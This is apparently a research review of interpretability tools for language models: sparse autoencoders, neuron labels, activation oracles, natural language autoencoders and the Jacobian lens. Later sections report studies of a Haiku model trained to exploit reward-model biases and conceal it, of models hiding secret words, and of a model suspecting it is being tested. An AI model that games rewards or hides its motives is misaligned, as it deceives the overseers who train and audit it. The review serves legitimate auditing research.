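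When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well with mostly wrong features.

Nobody knows the right features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones, all trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another, they did the same with the encoder weights, which determine what activates each feature. In a third, the feature directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

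| | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random start | Directions fixed | Encoder weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing score (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The causal editing test transfers features from one word to another. For example, replacing features of "Paris" with features of "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Partly random SAEs also did well on two other tests. Descriptions of features whose directions stayed near their random start scored 0.88 for accuracy, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. When researchers used the single best feature to detect a concept such as a profession, an SAE with fixed random directions and an ordinary one both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will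 correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The version closest to an ordinary SAE is less random than it sounds. If r is a random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, 0.8r + 0.6u satisfies the restriction. Training can set u to any such direction, so the feature can have a cosine of about 0.6 with a meaningful direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The versions with strictly fixed parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, and training still adjusted the rest of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, which seems right. High scores do not show that an SAE has found the network's features, but these results do not imply that SAEs would score low.

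### Different seeds, different features

If features are the network's real units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of them, and SAEs with 32,000 features trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

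Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so any single SAE misses features that people would find meaningful. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier researchers had reported over 90% agreement for smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2.

Two SAEs can find different features that span the same space. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same space, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so the 0.7 rule counts none of their features as shared.

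In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found something similar in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable features were active less often, so for a fair comparison the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. Even so, removing the unstable features changed GPT-2's predictions only slightly, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. The unstable features often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. Although they rarely reappeared individually, together they occupied similar subspaces in different SAEs.

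This is a good reply to the charge that the disagreements are just noise. It does not show that an unstable feature is a unit of the network, because only the subspace is reproducible. Stable features are better candidates, but SAEs of the same design share assumptions and could find the same features for that reason, even if those features are not units of the network.

More training data makes features more reproducible, which the usual scores barely reflect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the full-data SAE, but only 2% of its features closely matched the full-data SAE's features. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues also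 prove that the features will converge as the data grows, provided that training succeeds and all the best possible SAEs have the same features, but this second condition is itself in question.

### Does a larger dictionary find smaller parts?

When researchers enlarge an SAE's dictionary, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. In one early SAE, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from larger SAEs trained on GPT-2 into smaller ones to see what else changes. Some features improved the reconstruction because they captured something the smaller SAE had missed, such as a feature for "make sure". Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already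 captured, and some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once.

The penalty on active features can lead an SAE to learn features for combinations, such as "red triangle", instead of separate features for colour and shape. Representing three colours and three shapes separately takes six features, two of which are active for each coloured shape. With nine features, an SAE can have one for every combination and activate only one at a time, which reduces the penalty.

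Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE, to see whether the features had parts. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. They conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

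The evidence that smaller SAEs are incomplete is convincing, but the evidence about parts is weaker because the second SAE also assumes that its inputs are sums of a few directions. It would return a breakdown of almost anything, and it explained only 55% of the variance. But the parts resembled the features of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2, which would be surprising if the breakdown were arbitrary.

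In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea that basic features exist and that larger SAEs find more of them. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K basic features, and that every set of K features occurs together in sufficiently varied proportions. Blue squares that are always three parts blue to four parts square would violate the second assumption. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K active features, and that any smaller dictionary sometimes needs at least 2K. They also prove that an SAE with too small a dictionary will still find the most common features if its reconstruction is close to the best possible for its size.

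This led to three predictions, which they tested on two models that turn texts into vectors for purposes such as search:

- Larger SAEs should keep many of the features that smaller ones find. About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had counterparts in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share features. They shared 26 to 59%, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance.
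- Sufficiently large SAEs should contain both broad and narrow features. On three sets of nested categories, including places and species, features matched the categories best at the two largest sizes.

For some categories, a broad feature got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered in the largest SAEs. This dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs activate more features, so features may split mainly because the limit on active features is too strict.

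These predictions could have failed, which makes them better evidence than a good reconstruction. But they are not very precise, since "many" could mean 20% or 90%. Common words and topics might also produce persistent features in a network with random weights, so persistence does not show that a network uses a feature in its computations. The theory is consistent with Korznikov and colleagues' finding that SAEs recover the most common directions first. It does not apply to the SAEs that found almost none of the equally common directions, because their reconstructions were far from the best possible. Those SAEs do show that training can fail to meet the theorem's conditions even on ideal data.

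### The strong feature hypothesis

Paulo and Belrose point out that some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model, perhaps to check that it will never lie. This plan depends on what is sometimes called the *strong feature hypothesis*, that a network computes entirely with features that are directions and that a person can understand each one on its own. Researchers have found many such features, but this doesn't show that networks use nothing else.

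A network may contain knowledge that none of its features represents. A chess program can move its knights correctly without containing a statement of the rule, because the rule is implicit in how its parts work together. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. Some of it seems unavoidable, because if a player decides on a move by consulting a mental chessboard, we still have to explain how the player chooses a move on that board. Similarly, finding an "Arabic" feature does not explain how a network recognises Arabic. The feature might just detect the alphabet or it might depend on grammar, and we have to study the computation that activates it to find out.

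A feature may also have no meaning on its own. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter does not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A feature that worked like this counter would be incomprehensible to someone who looked only at the texts that activate it. If researchers judge features by how easily they can describe such texts, they will count this one as a failure of the SAE, even if the network depends on it. Their measure then favours features that fit the hypothesis.

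Steering experiments, such as those on rhymes and on the choice between "a" and "an", give better support than descriptions do. Their results could have turned out differently, and they show that some features affect a model much as their labels suggest.

They do not show that the model's computation divides into these features rather than others, since even SAEs with fixed random directions scored around 0.6 on causal editing. In that test, however, Korznikov and colleagues trained a mask to choose which features to transfer, and the mask may account for much of the score. This is less of a concern when steering with one feature chosen in advance. Neither result requires the strong feature hypothesis. Without that hypothesis, SAEs can still be useful for exploring a model and changing its behaviour, but even a long list of features cannot establish that the model contains nothing dangerous.

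### Reading neurons without a dictionary

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata had helped discover the circuit that first introduced superposition to the field. That circuit, in the image-recognition model InceptionV1, seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Researchers thought this stored the car feature for later layers to recover, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

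The rest of the argument about image models depends on retraining. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions with later improvements to the architecture, but with the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. With less room, the network's neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not mix unrelated ones.

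In preliminary figures for the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata reports that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gradually extends to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

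*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes several objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

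Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% conflict less than they seem to, because labelling a neuron is much easier than explaining what a network does with it. In the two-bit network, both hidden units have perfect labels, "a" and "b", but someone who knew only the labels could not tell that the output ignores b. Even if every neuron were legible, a large transformer would still have superposition in its residual stream. It has many more MLP neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' outputs must overlap when the model adds them to the stream.

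Reading neurons directly removes some assumptions, because it requires no dictionary size, no penalty on active features and no random seed for a second network. In an MLP layer, neurons are also a less arbitrary choice than directions in the residual stream. The layer applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating them would change what the layer computes.

Labeling neurons requires other assumptions, about how weak an activation can be and still count, and about what counts as one thing. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weak activations include other voyages and steam engines, and acknowledges that the percentages depend on such decisions. "Related" is even more flexible. The most famous polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now explains it by a V shape that they share. People are good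 at finding such links after the fact. If judges accept any plausible link, they will report few arbitrary mixtures even in a network full of them. To measure this effect, one could combine examples from two randomly chosen neurons and see how often judges who didn't know they were combined still found a single job or two related ones.

Some of Cammarata's evidence is less open to this objection. During training, one neuron responded first to "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", and nobody can produce that order by inventing a link afterwards. The improvement in the retrained versions of InceptionV1 is also hard to explain by generous labels alone if Cammarata judged the old and new networks by the same standard, though better tools for inspecting neurons may account for part of it.

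## Descriptions in words: automated labels and activation decoders

Researchers usually have a language model label SAE features, because people can't read the texts that activate each of a million features. They have also begun to train language models that take in activations and describe them in free text. The results are easy to read, but a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything, so plausibility is weak evidence that a description is true.

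### Labeling units automatically

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of texts and record how active the unit is on each token.
2. Show a language model the texts with the highest activations and ask what they have in common. The answer becomes the label.
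3. Give a language model the label and some other texts, and ask it to predict the unit's activations.
4. Score the label by how closely the predictions correlate with the real activations.

Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 of a million texts. The 40 texts with the highest activations all mention Christmas, and the other 960 mention other dates in December. A language model that sees 20 of the top 40 will propose the label "Christmas". If researchers test this label on the other 20 and on 20 random texts, which will very probably not activate the neuron, the label will be right on all 40 test texts. But it covers only 4% of the texts that activate the neuron. The test does not reveal this because its active texts, though new to the language model, also come from the top 40.

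The concept a neuron appears to represent can also depend on the collection of texts used. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. The sentences that most activated a neuron often seemed to share one simple concept, but the top sentences from another collection suggested a different one. The researchers attributed this partly to each collection covering only a narrow range of possible sentences.

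In 2023 Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels more strictly. They read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others, so the label "Christmas" would fail for a neuron that is also active on other dates in December. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether these carried the concept to the model's output. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the interventions had little or none of the predicted effect.

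Another approach is to generate new inputs from the label. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for image-recognition networks in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. They proposed labels for a neuron based on the images that activated it most, generated new images from each label, and measured how often these activated the neuron strongly. One neuron's top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Images generated from the coat label activated the neuron strongly 98% of the time, compared with 26% for the beard label.

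On a larger network, the labels from this method had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. That comparison is partly circular, because the new method discards labels with low activation rates and the average covers only the rest. On a separate measure of label quality in the network's final layer, the two methods scored almost the same. The test can also pass a label that is too narrow. If most generated images of curly coats show dogs, a neuron that responds to all dogs will pass as a detector of curly coats.

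### Training a model to describe activations

An *activation decoder* is a language model that receives activations from another model, the target, and describes them in words. The Jacobian lens, by comparison, only scores single tokens. The simplest activation decoder, Patchscopes, needs no training. Researchers insert an activation into an unfinished prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and let a copy of the target complete it.

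LatentQA, from 2024, adds a step that trains the decoder on conversations in which a system prompt told the assistant to, for example, act like a pirate. The decoder receives activations from a conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to give the known answer. Researchers scored such decoders on narrow tasks, including questions about simple facts such as a country's currency.

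Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mix of about a million examples. They kept LatentQA's questions and added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. They also added a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the place where the activations came from. To insert an activation v, they add it to the decoder's own activation h at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

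h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

These *activation oracles* were scored partly on information that never appears in the prompt. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

Most of this training needs questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained decoders for Anthropic's models without such questions. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models. A *verbalizer* turns an activation h into a text z, and a *reconstructor* R turns z back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

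‖h − R(z)‖².

The main score for the NLAs is the share of variance in activations that their reconstructions explain, which was 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers also checked whether a reader could work out facts such as a user's occupation from the texts.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or even meaningful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had told Claude to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that training on these summaries introduces unknown biases. If an NLA describes an activation in terms of expectations and plans, that wording may partly reflect the style of the summaries.

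### Does the decoder read the activation?

Suppose a target model receives the prompt "My name is Alice", and a decoder outputs "Alice is English". The target may have inferred this, or the decoder may have recovered only the name from the activation and inferred the nationality itself. In the second case, the decoder would give the same output whether or not the target had inferred a nationality, so the output would not be evidence that the target had.

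Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by removing the activations. On a set of factual questions from earlier research, a decoder trained on LatentQA's data and given the activations of Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly. The ordinary model, given only the text of the prompt and the question, also got 64%. For another model, Ministral, the decoder got 61% and the model given only the text got 68%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, and answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as the decoder on most of the tasks. The decoder may still use the activations, but scores on this benchmark can't show whether it does.

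Next, Li and colleagues trained target models, but not the decoder, on facts about invented people. When the facts fitted stereotypes associated with each name, the LatentQA decoder got the country of origin right 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when the names and facts were all fantasy words. Decoders reading a model trained on the shuffled facts scored higher when the researchers marked their answers against the original, stereotyped facts than against the shuffled ones, which shows that the answers came from the decoders' own associations with the names rather than from what the target had learned.

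Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the decoder on a fantasy world that the target had no information about. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, but this one scored 12 to 45% on the six kinds of fact. Guessing explains some of this, since each kind had at most ten possible answers. Even so, the decoder gave specific answers about facts that the target did not contain.

Karvonen and colleagues got somewhat better results on a similar test with shuffled facts. Their oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The scores are low, but the activations may not contain much more information, since Li and colleagues had found that a linear probe reached only 25% on a related dataset.

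Another test keeps the words the same and changes only what came before them. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a model maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number, and took activations from phrases that occurred in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same verdict for both in 53 of 54 cases. When nothing was missing, it reported missing information 59% of the time. This counts against the oracle only if the activations at those words encode whether a number is missing, which a separate probe could have checked.

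The study also found a clear case of a decoder answering from its own knowledge. An oracle made from the Chinese model Qwen3 sometimes revealed more about topics that Qwen3 censors without activations than with them. Training Qwen3 as an oracle had apparently weakened the censorship. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends testing without activations as a standard check.

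Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some of the poor results come from a tendency to answer "no". On one sycophancy test, an oracle was 50% accurate, no better than guessing, but had an AUROC of 0.83 when they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This tendency probably doesn't explain all the poor results, because Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUROC of only 0.60 on their own sycophancy test, though with just 20 prompts.

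The best evidence that decoders do read activations comes from models trained to hint at secret words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes three copies of a model, each with a different secret word. When the three copies processed the same text, the verbalizer gave three different answers. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the difference, because both were the same each time and the verbalizer had been trained only on the original model.

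However, planted secrets may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training a model on a narrow topic biases its activations so strongly that simple tools can identify the topic, even from activations on random text. The secret-word models that Karvonen and colleagues used were trained mostly on ordinary conversations, which should reduce this problem. An oracle's failure to find a secret can also be misleading. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle built from a model with a secret word rarely recovers that model's word. The oracle may have inherited the model's training not to say the word.

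### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

An NLA checks its descriptions by having the reconstructor recover the activation from the text. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, a successful reconstruction shows that the text has enough information to recreate the activation, not that the text describes it correctly. In an NLA for the two-bit network, for example, the verbalizer could describe the hidden layer (1, 0) as "a is 1, and the bits differ". The reconstructor could work out both bits from this, so the score would be perfect, although the network never compares the bits. The score would also be perfect if the verbalizer wrote "apple", "pear", "plum" and "fig" for the four states.

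Real NLAs produce descriptions that are informative but unreliable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Another language model that saw only the NLA's description picked the original text's true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. But the original text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. For a sentence about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA gave three different names, all wrong.

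Some of these claims may be true of the activation even if the text doesn't support them. For example, an NLA might correctly identify a word that the model predicted would come next. But many are errors about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In three open models that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

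Lek and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions contain more than the general topic. They compared the descriptions of closely related texts with different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Within a few hundred steps of the main training, the correct description made the right answer roughly 3 to 11 times as probable as the wrong description did. Descriptions can therefore convey specific information even when the text doesn't support most of their claims.

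In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one claim at a time in descriptions from a released NLA to test which claims the reconstruction depends on. Reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it detects real dependence at the same rate, the true figure would be nearer 7%, which is still small. The reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the gist of a description, so a good reconstruction score is little evidence for any particular detail.

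Dingeto also trained NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose contents were known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. An independent reconstructor, trained without their texts, barely used the coded statements but still used the true ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the NLAs do not seem to rely on exact wording. But a code can also use the meaning of a false statement. If "the fox is red" stands for a sad ending, "le renard est roux" will work just as well, so replacing the reconstructor is a better test.

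### Rhymes, tests and hidden motives

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made similar changes to related words. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended.

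The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into effective interventions. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because the steering direction comes from the two texts. A reconstructor that can turn "mouse" into a direction might change the rhyme even if the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit that the activation did not encode. One could check this by making the same edit in a description of an unrelated activation.

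Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to test whether Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested this for more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model's own output never mentioned it. Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so they checked whether the measure changes as it should. It was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards a direction for awareness of being tested, and fell when they steered away from it.

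The first two results would also appear if the verbalizer recovered the gist of the text and itself inferred whether it looked like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this less likely because the verbalizer sees only one activation at a time, not the whole conversation. Steering is better evidence because it changes the activations directly. But the researchers found the steering direction by comparing a prompt that mentions testing with one that does not, so the verbalizer may be detecting the topic of testing rather than a belief that a test is under way.

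Another experiment used a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned from fabricated documents about supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents with access to an NLA could identify this motive without seeing the training data, while agents with an SAE could not do so reliably. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already contained what that model had learned. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters for the claim that the model was thinking about reward models at a particular token, because the verbalizer may be drawing on its own weights rather than on the activation. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an unaltered Haiku would help to distinguish these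 two sources.

### Checking a model's explanations of itself

Language models can also explain their own answers, and researchers have started to compare these explanations with what other methods find inside the model. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) did this for two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. A model might answer "Sweden" and explain that the director was Ingmar Bergman. The researchers used Patchscopes to decode the model's activations at places where earlier research had found intermediate answers like this one. If "Ingmar Bergman" appeared in at least one decoded text, they counted the explanation as faithful.

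Any error that Patchscopes makes becomes an error in the verdict. It can miss a concept that is there, and Li and colleagues found it only 38% accurate on simple facts for Llama. It can also report a concept that the activation doesn't contain. The decoder is a copy of the same model, so it has also learned that Ingmar Bergman directed *Persona* and might produce his name from an activation that contains only the title.

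Suppose 80 of 100 explanations name a concept that the model used. Patchscopes finds such concepts 70% of the time, and it also reports 20% of the concepts that the model did not use. It will accept 56 faithful explanations and 4 unfaithful ones, so measured faithfulness will be 60% instead of 80%. Of the 40 explanations it rejects, 24 will be faithful.

This makes the results hard to interpret. When Google's Gemma 2 models answered correctly, the share of faithful explanations rose with model size, from 48% to 61% to 69%. Larger models may explain themselves more faithfully, but they are also better decoders, which could account for the rise. Patchscopes found the correct intermediate answer in only 48 to 65% of the cases where a model answered correctly. Bhan and colleagues suggest that models often take shortcuts, but Patchscopes may have missed intermediate answers that the models did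 compute.

They also used these verdicts as labels to train a probe to recognise faithful explanations, then steered models along the direction it found. By the same measure, the steering made 9 to 11% of unfaithful explanations faithful. If the verdicts are systematically wrong, the probe can learn the error, which will then appear as an improvement in the final score.

Bhan and colleagues tested explanations of text classifications differently, by removing the direction for a concept that the explanation mentioned and measuring whether the model became less confident in its answer. This tests whether the model used the concept, without involving a decoder, but it depends on having the right direction. If the direction for "business" also carries information about world politics, removing it could make an explanation that wrongly mentions business look faithful.

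Researchers who insert a concept into a model themselves don't need a second method to find it. In the experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. In successful trials, the model named the right concept before the injection had influenced its text. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. Models may still have invented the details they added to their reports of injected thoughts. An injected vector is also an unusual disturbance, so detecting one does not show that a model can accurately explain its ordinary reasoning.

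## A full case: looking for a global workspace with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) also translates activations into words, but without a second language model. It scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly an activation disposes the model, on average, to say it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) uses the lens to argue that Anthropic's Claude models have something like a global workspace, which some neuroscientists consider the basis of consciousness. One defining property of a workspace is that its contents are available for report. Because the lens identifies representations by that property, some of the paper's later tests were almost bound to succeed, and it is hard to tell which ones.

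Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. It says that the brain contains many specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, from which all the processors can read it. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory's neural version, describe two of its signatures in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The first, called *ignition*, is a sudden, widespread surge of activity about a quarter of a second after a stimulus strong enough to reach awareness, whereas the activity from a weaker stimulus dies away. The second is that attending to one thing can delay or prevent awareness of another.

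Gurnee and colleagues make a claim about what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They tested whether Claude can report what the lens finds, control it when instructed, reason with it silently and use it for many purposes. They also tested whether routine processing can work without it.

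### How the lens works

Suppose we slightly change the activation h at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activation at that position and at later ones. For a small enough change the effect is linear, so a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over token positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

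J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all passages.

To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own last step, which rescales the result and uses a matrix W_U to give every token a score:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the *J-lens vector* for one token. Apart from the rescaling, it is the direction in which a small step raises that token's average score fastest. The averaging is meant to separate the model's general disposition to say a word from whatever it does with that word in one passage.

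In the two-bit network the output is h₁, so the Jacobian is (1, 0) for every input and the lens correctly ignores b. Suppose another network computed XOR from the same hidden units, as h₁ + h₂ − 2h₁h₂. The derivative with respect to h₁ would be 1 − 2h₂, which is 1 when b = 0 and −1 when b = 1. These values average to zero, as do the derivatives with respect to h₂, so the lens would find nothing even though the output depends on both bits. The lens favours directions that push towards the same words in most contexts.

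A model has more tokens than dimensions, so weighted sums of J-lens vectors can usually produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the activations that are sums, with positive weights, of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such sum, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

Their main intervention swaps two concepts. If the columns of V are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", they measure how much of each the activation contains, c = V⁺h (V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V), exchange the two amounts to get c′, and set

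h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

If "spider" were (1, 0, 0), "ant" were (0, 1, 0) and h were (3, 1, 5), the result would be (1, 3, 5). Everything outside the two directions stays the same.

Two older methods also turn activations into lists of tokens. The *logit lens* applies the model's last step directly, without J_ℓ, and the *tuned lens* trains a linear map to predict the model's output. One test question had the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards (on a scale of 0 to 100), while the J-lens gave "Mars" first. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Its developers count this as an advantage because they want to see the steps before the answer.

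### What the definition already implies

For each property, we can ask what the lens would have shown in a model without a workspace. The table gives the main results, mostly for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Property | Result | Comparison | Does it follow from how the lens works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A swapped-in item reached the top five answers in 88% of trials | 5% for the part of the concept outside the J-space | Almost entirely |
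| Control by instruction | Concepts the model was told to think about often appeared in the lens | Almost never without an instruction | No |
| Internal reasoning | Swapping the J-space part of an unspoken step gave the predicted answer in 61% of trials | 28% for the part outside the J-space | No, but success is more likely |
| Flexible use | The same kind of swap changed answers to different questions as predicted in 76 of 192 trials | 42 of 48 for countries, 0 of 48 for numbers | No, but success is more likely |
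| Selectivity | Swaps changed reports and inferences in nearly every trial | Little effect on continuing a text | No, unless the result defines "routine" |
| Layer band | Meaningful content from about layer 38 to layer 92 | Noise before, the next token after | The end does, and the start might |
| Capacity | About 25 J-lens vectors active at once | Random directions | Partly |
| Broadcast | MLP layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about 10 times as much as random directions | About 1 for the outputs of single neurons | No, but success is more likely |

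To test whether the model can report what the lens finds, Gurnee and colleagues asked it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word ranked high in the lens. When they swapped the "Soccer" vector for the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". A J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes the model more likely to say its token, so it would have been strange if this had failed.

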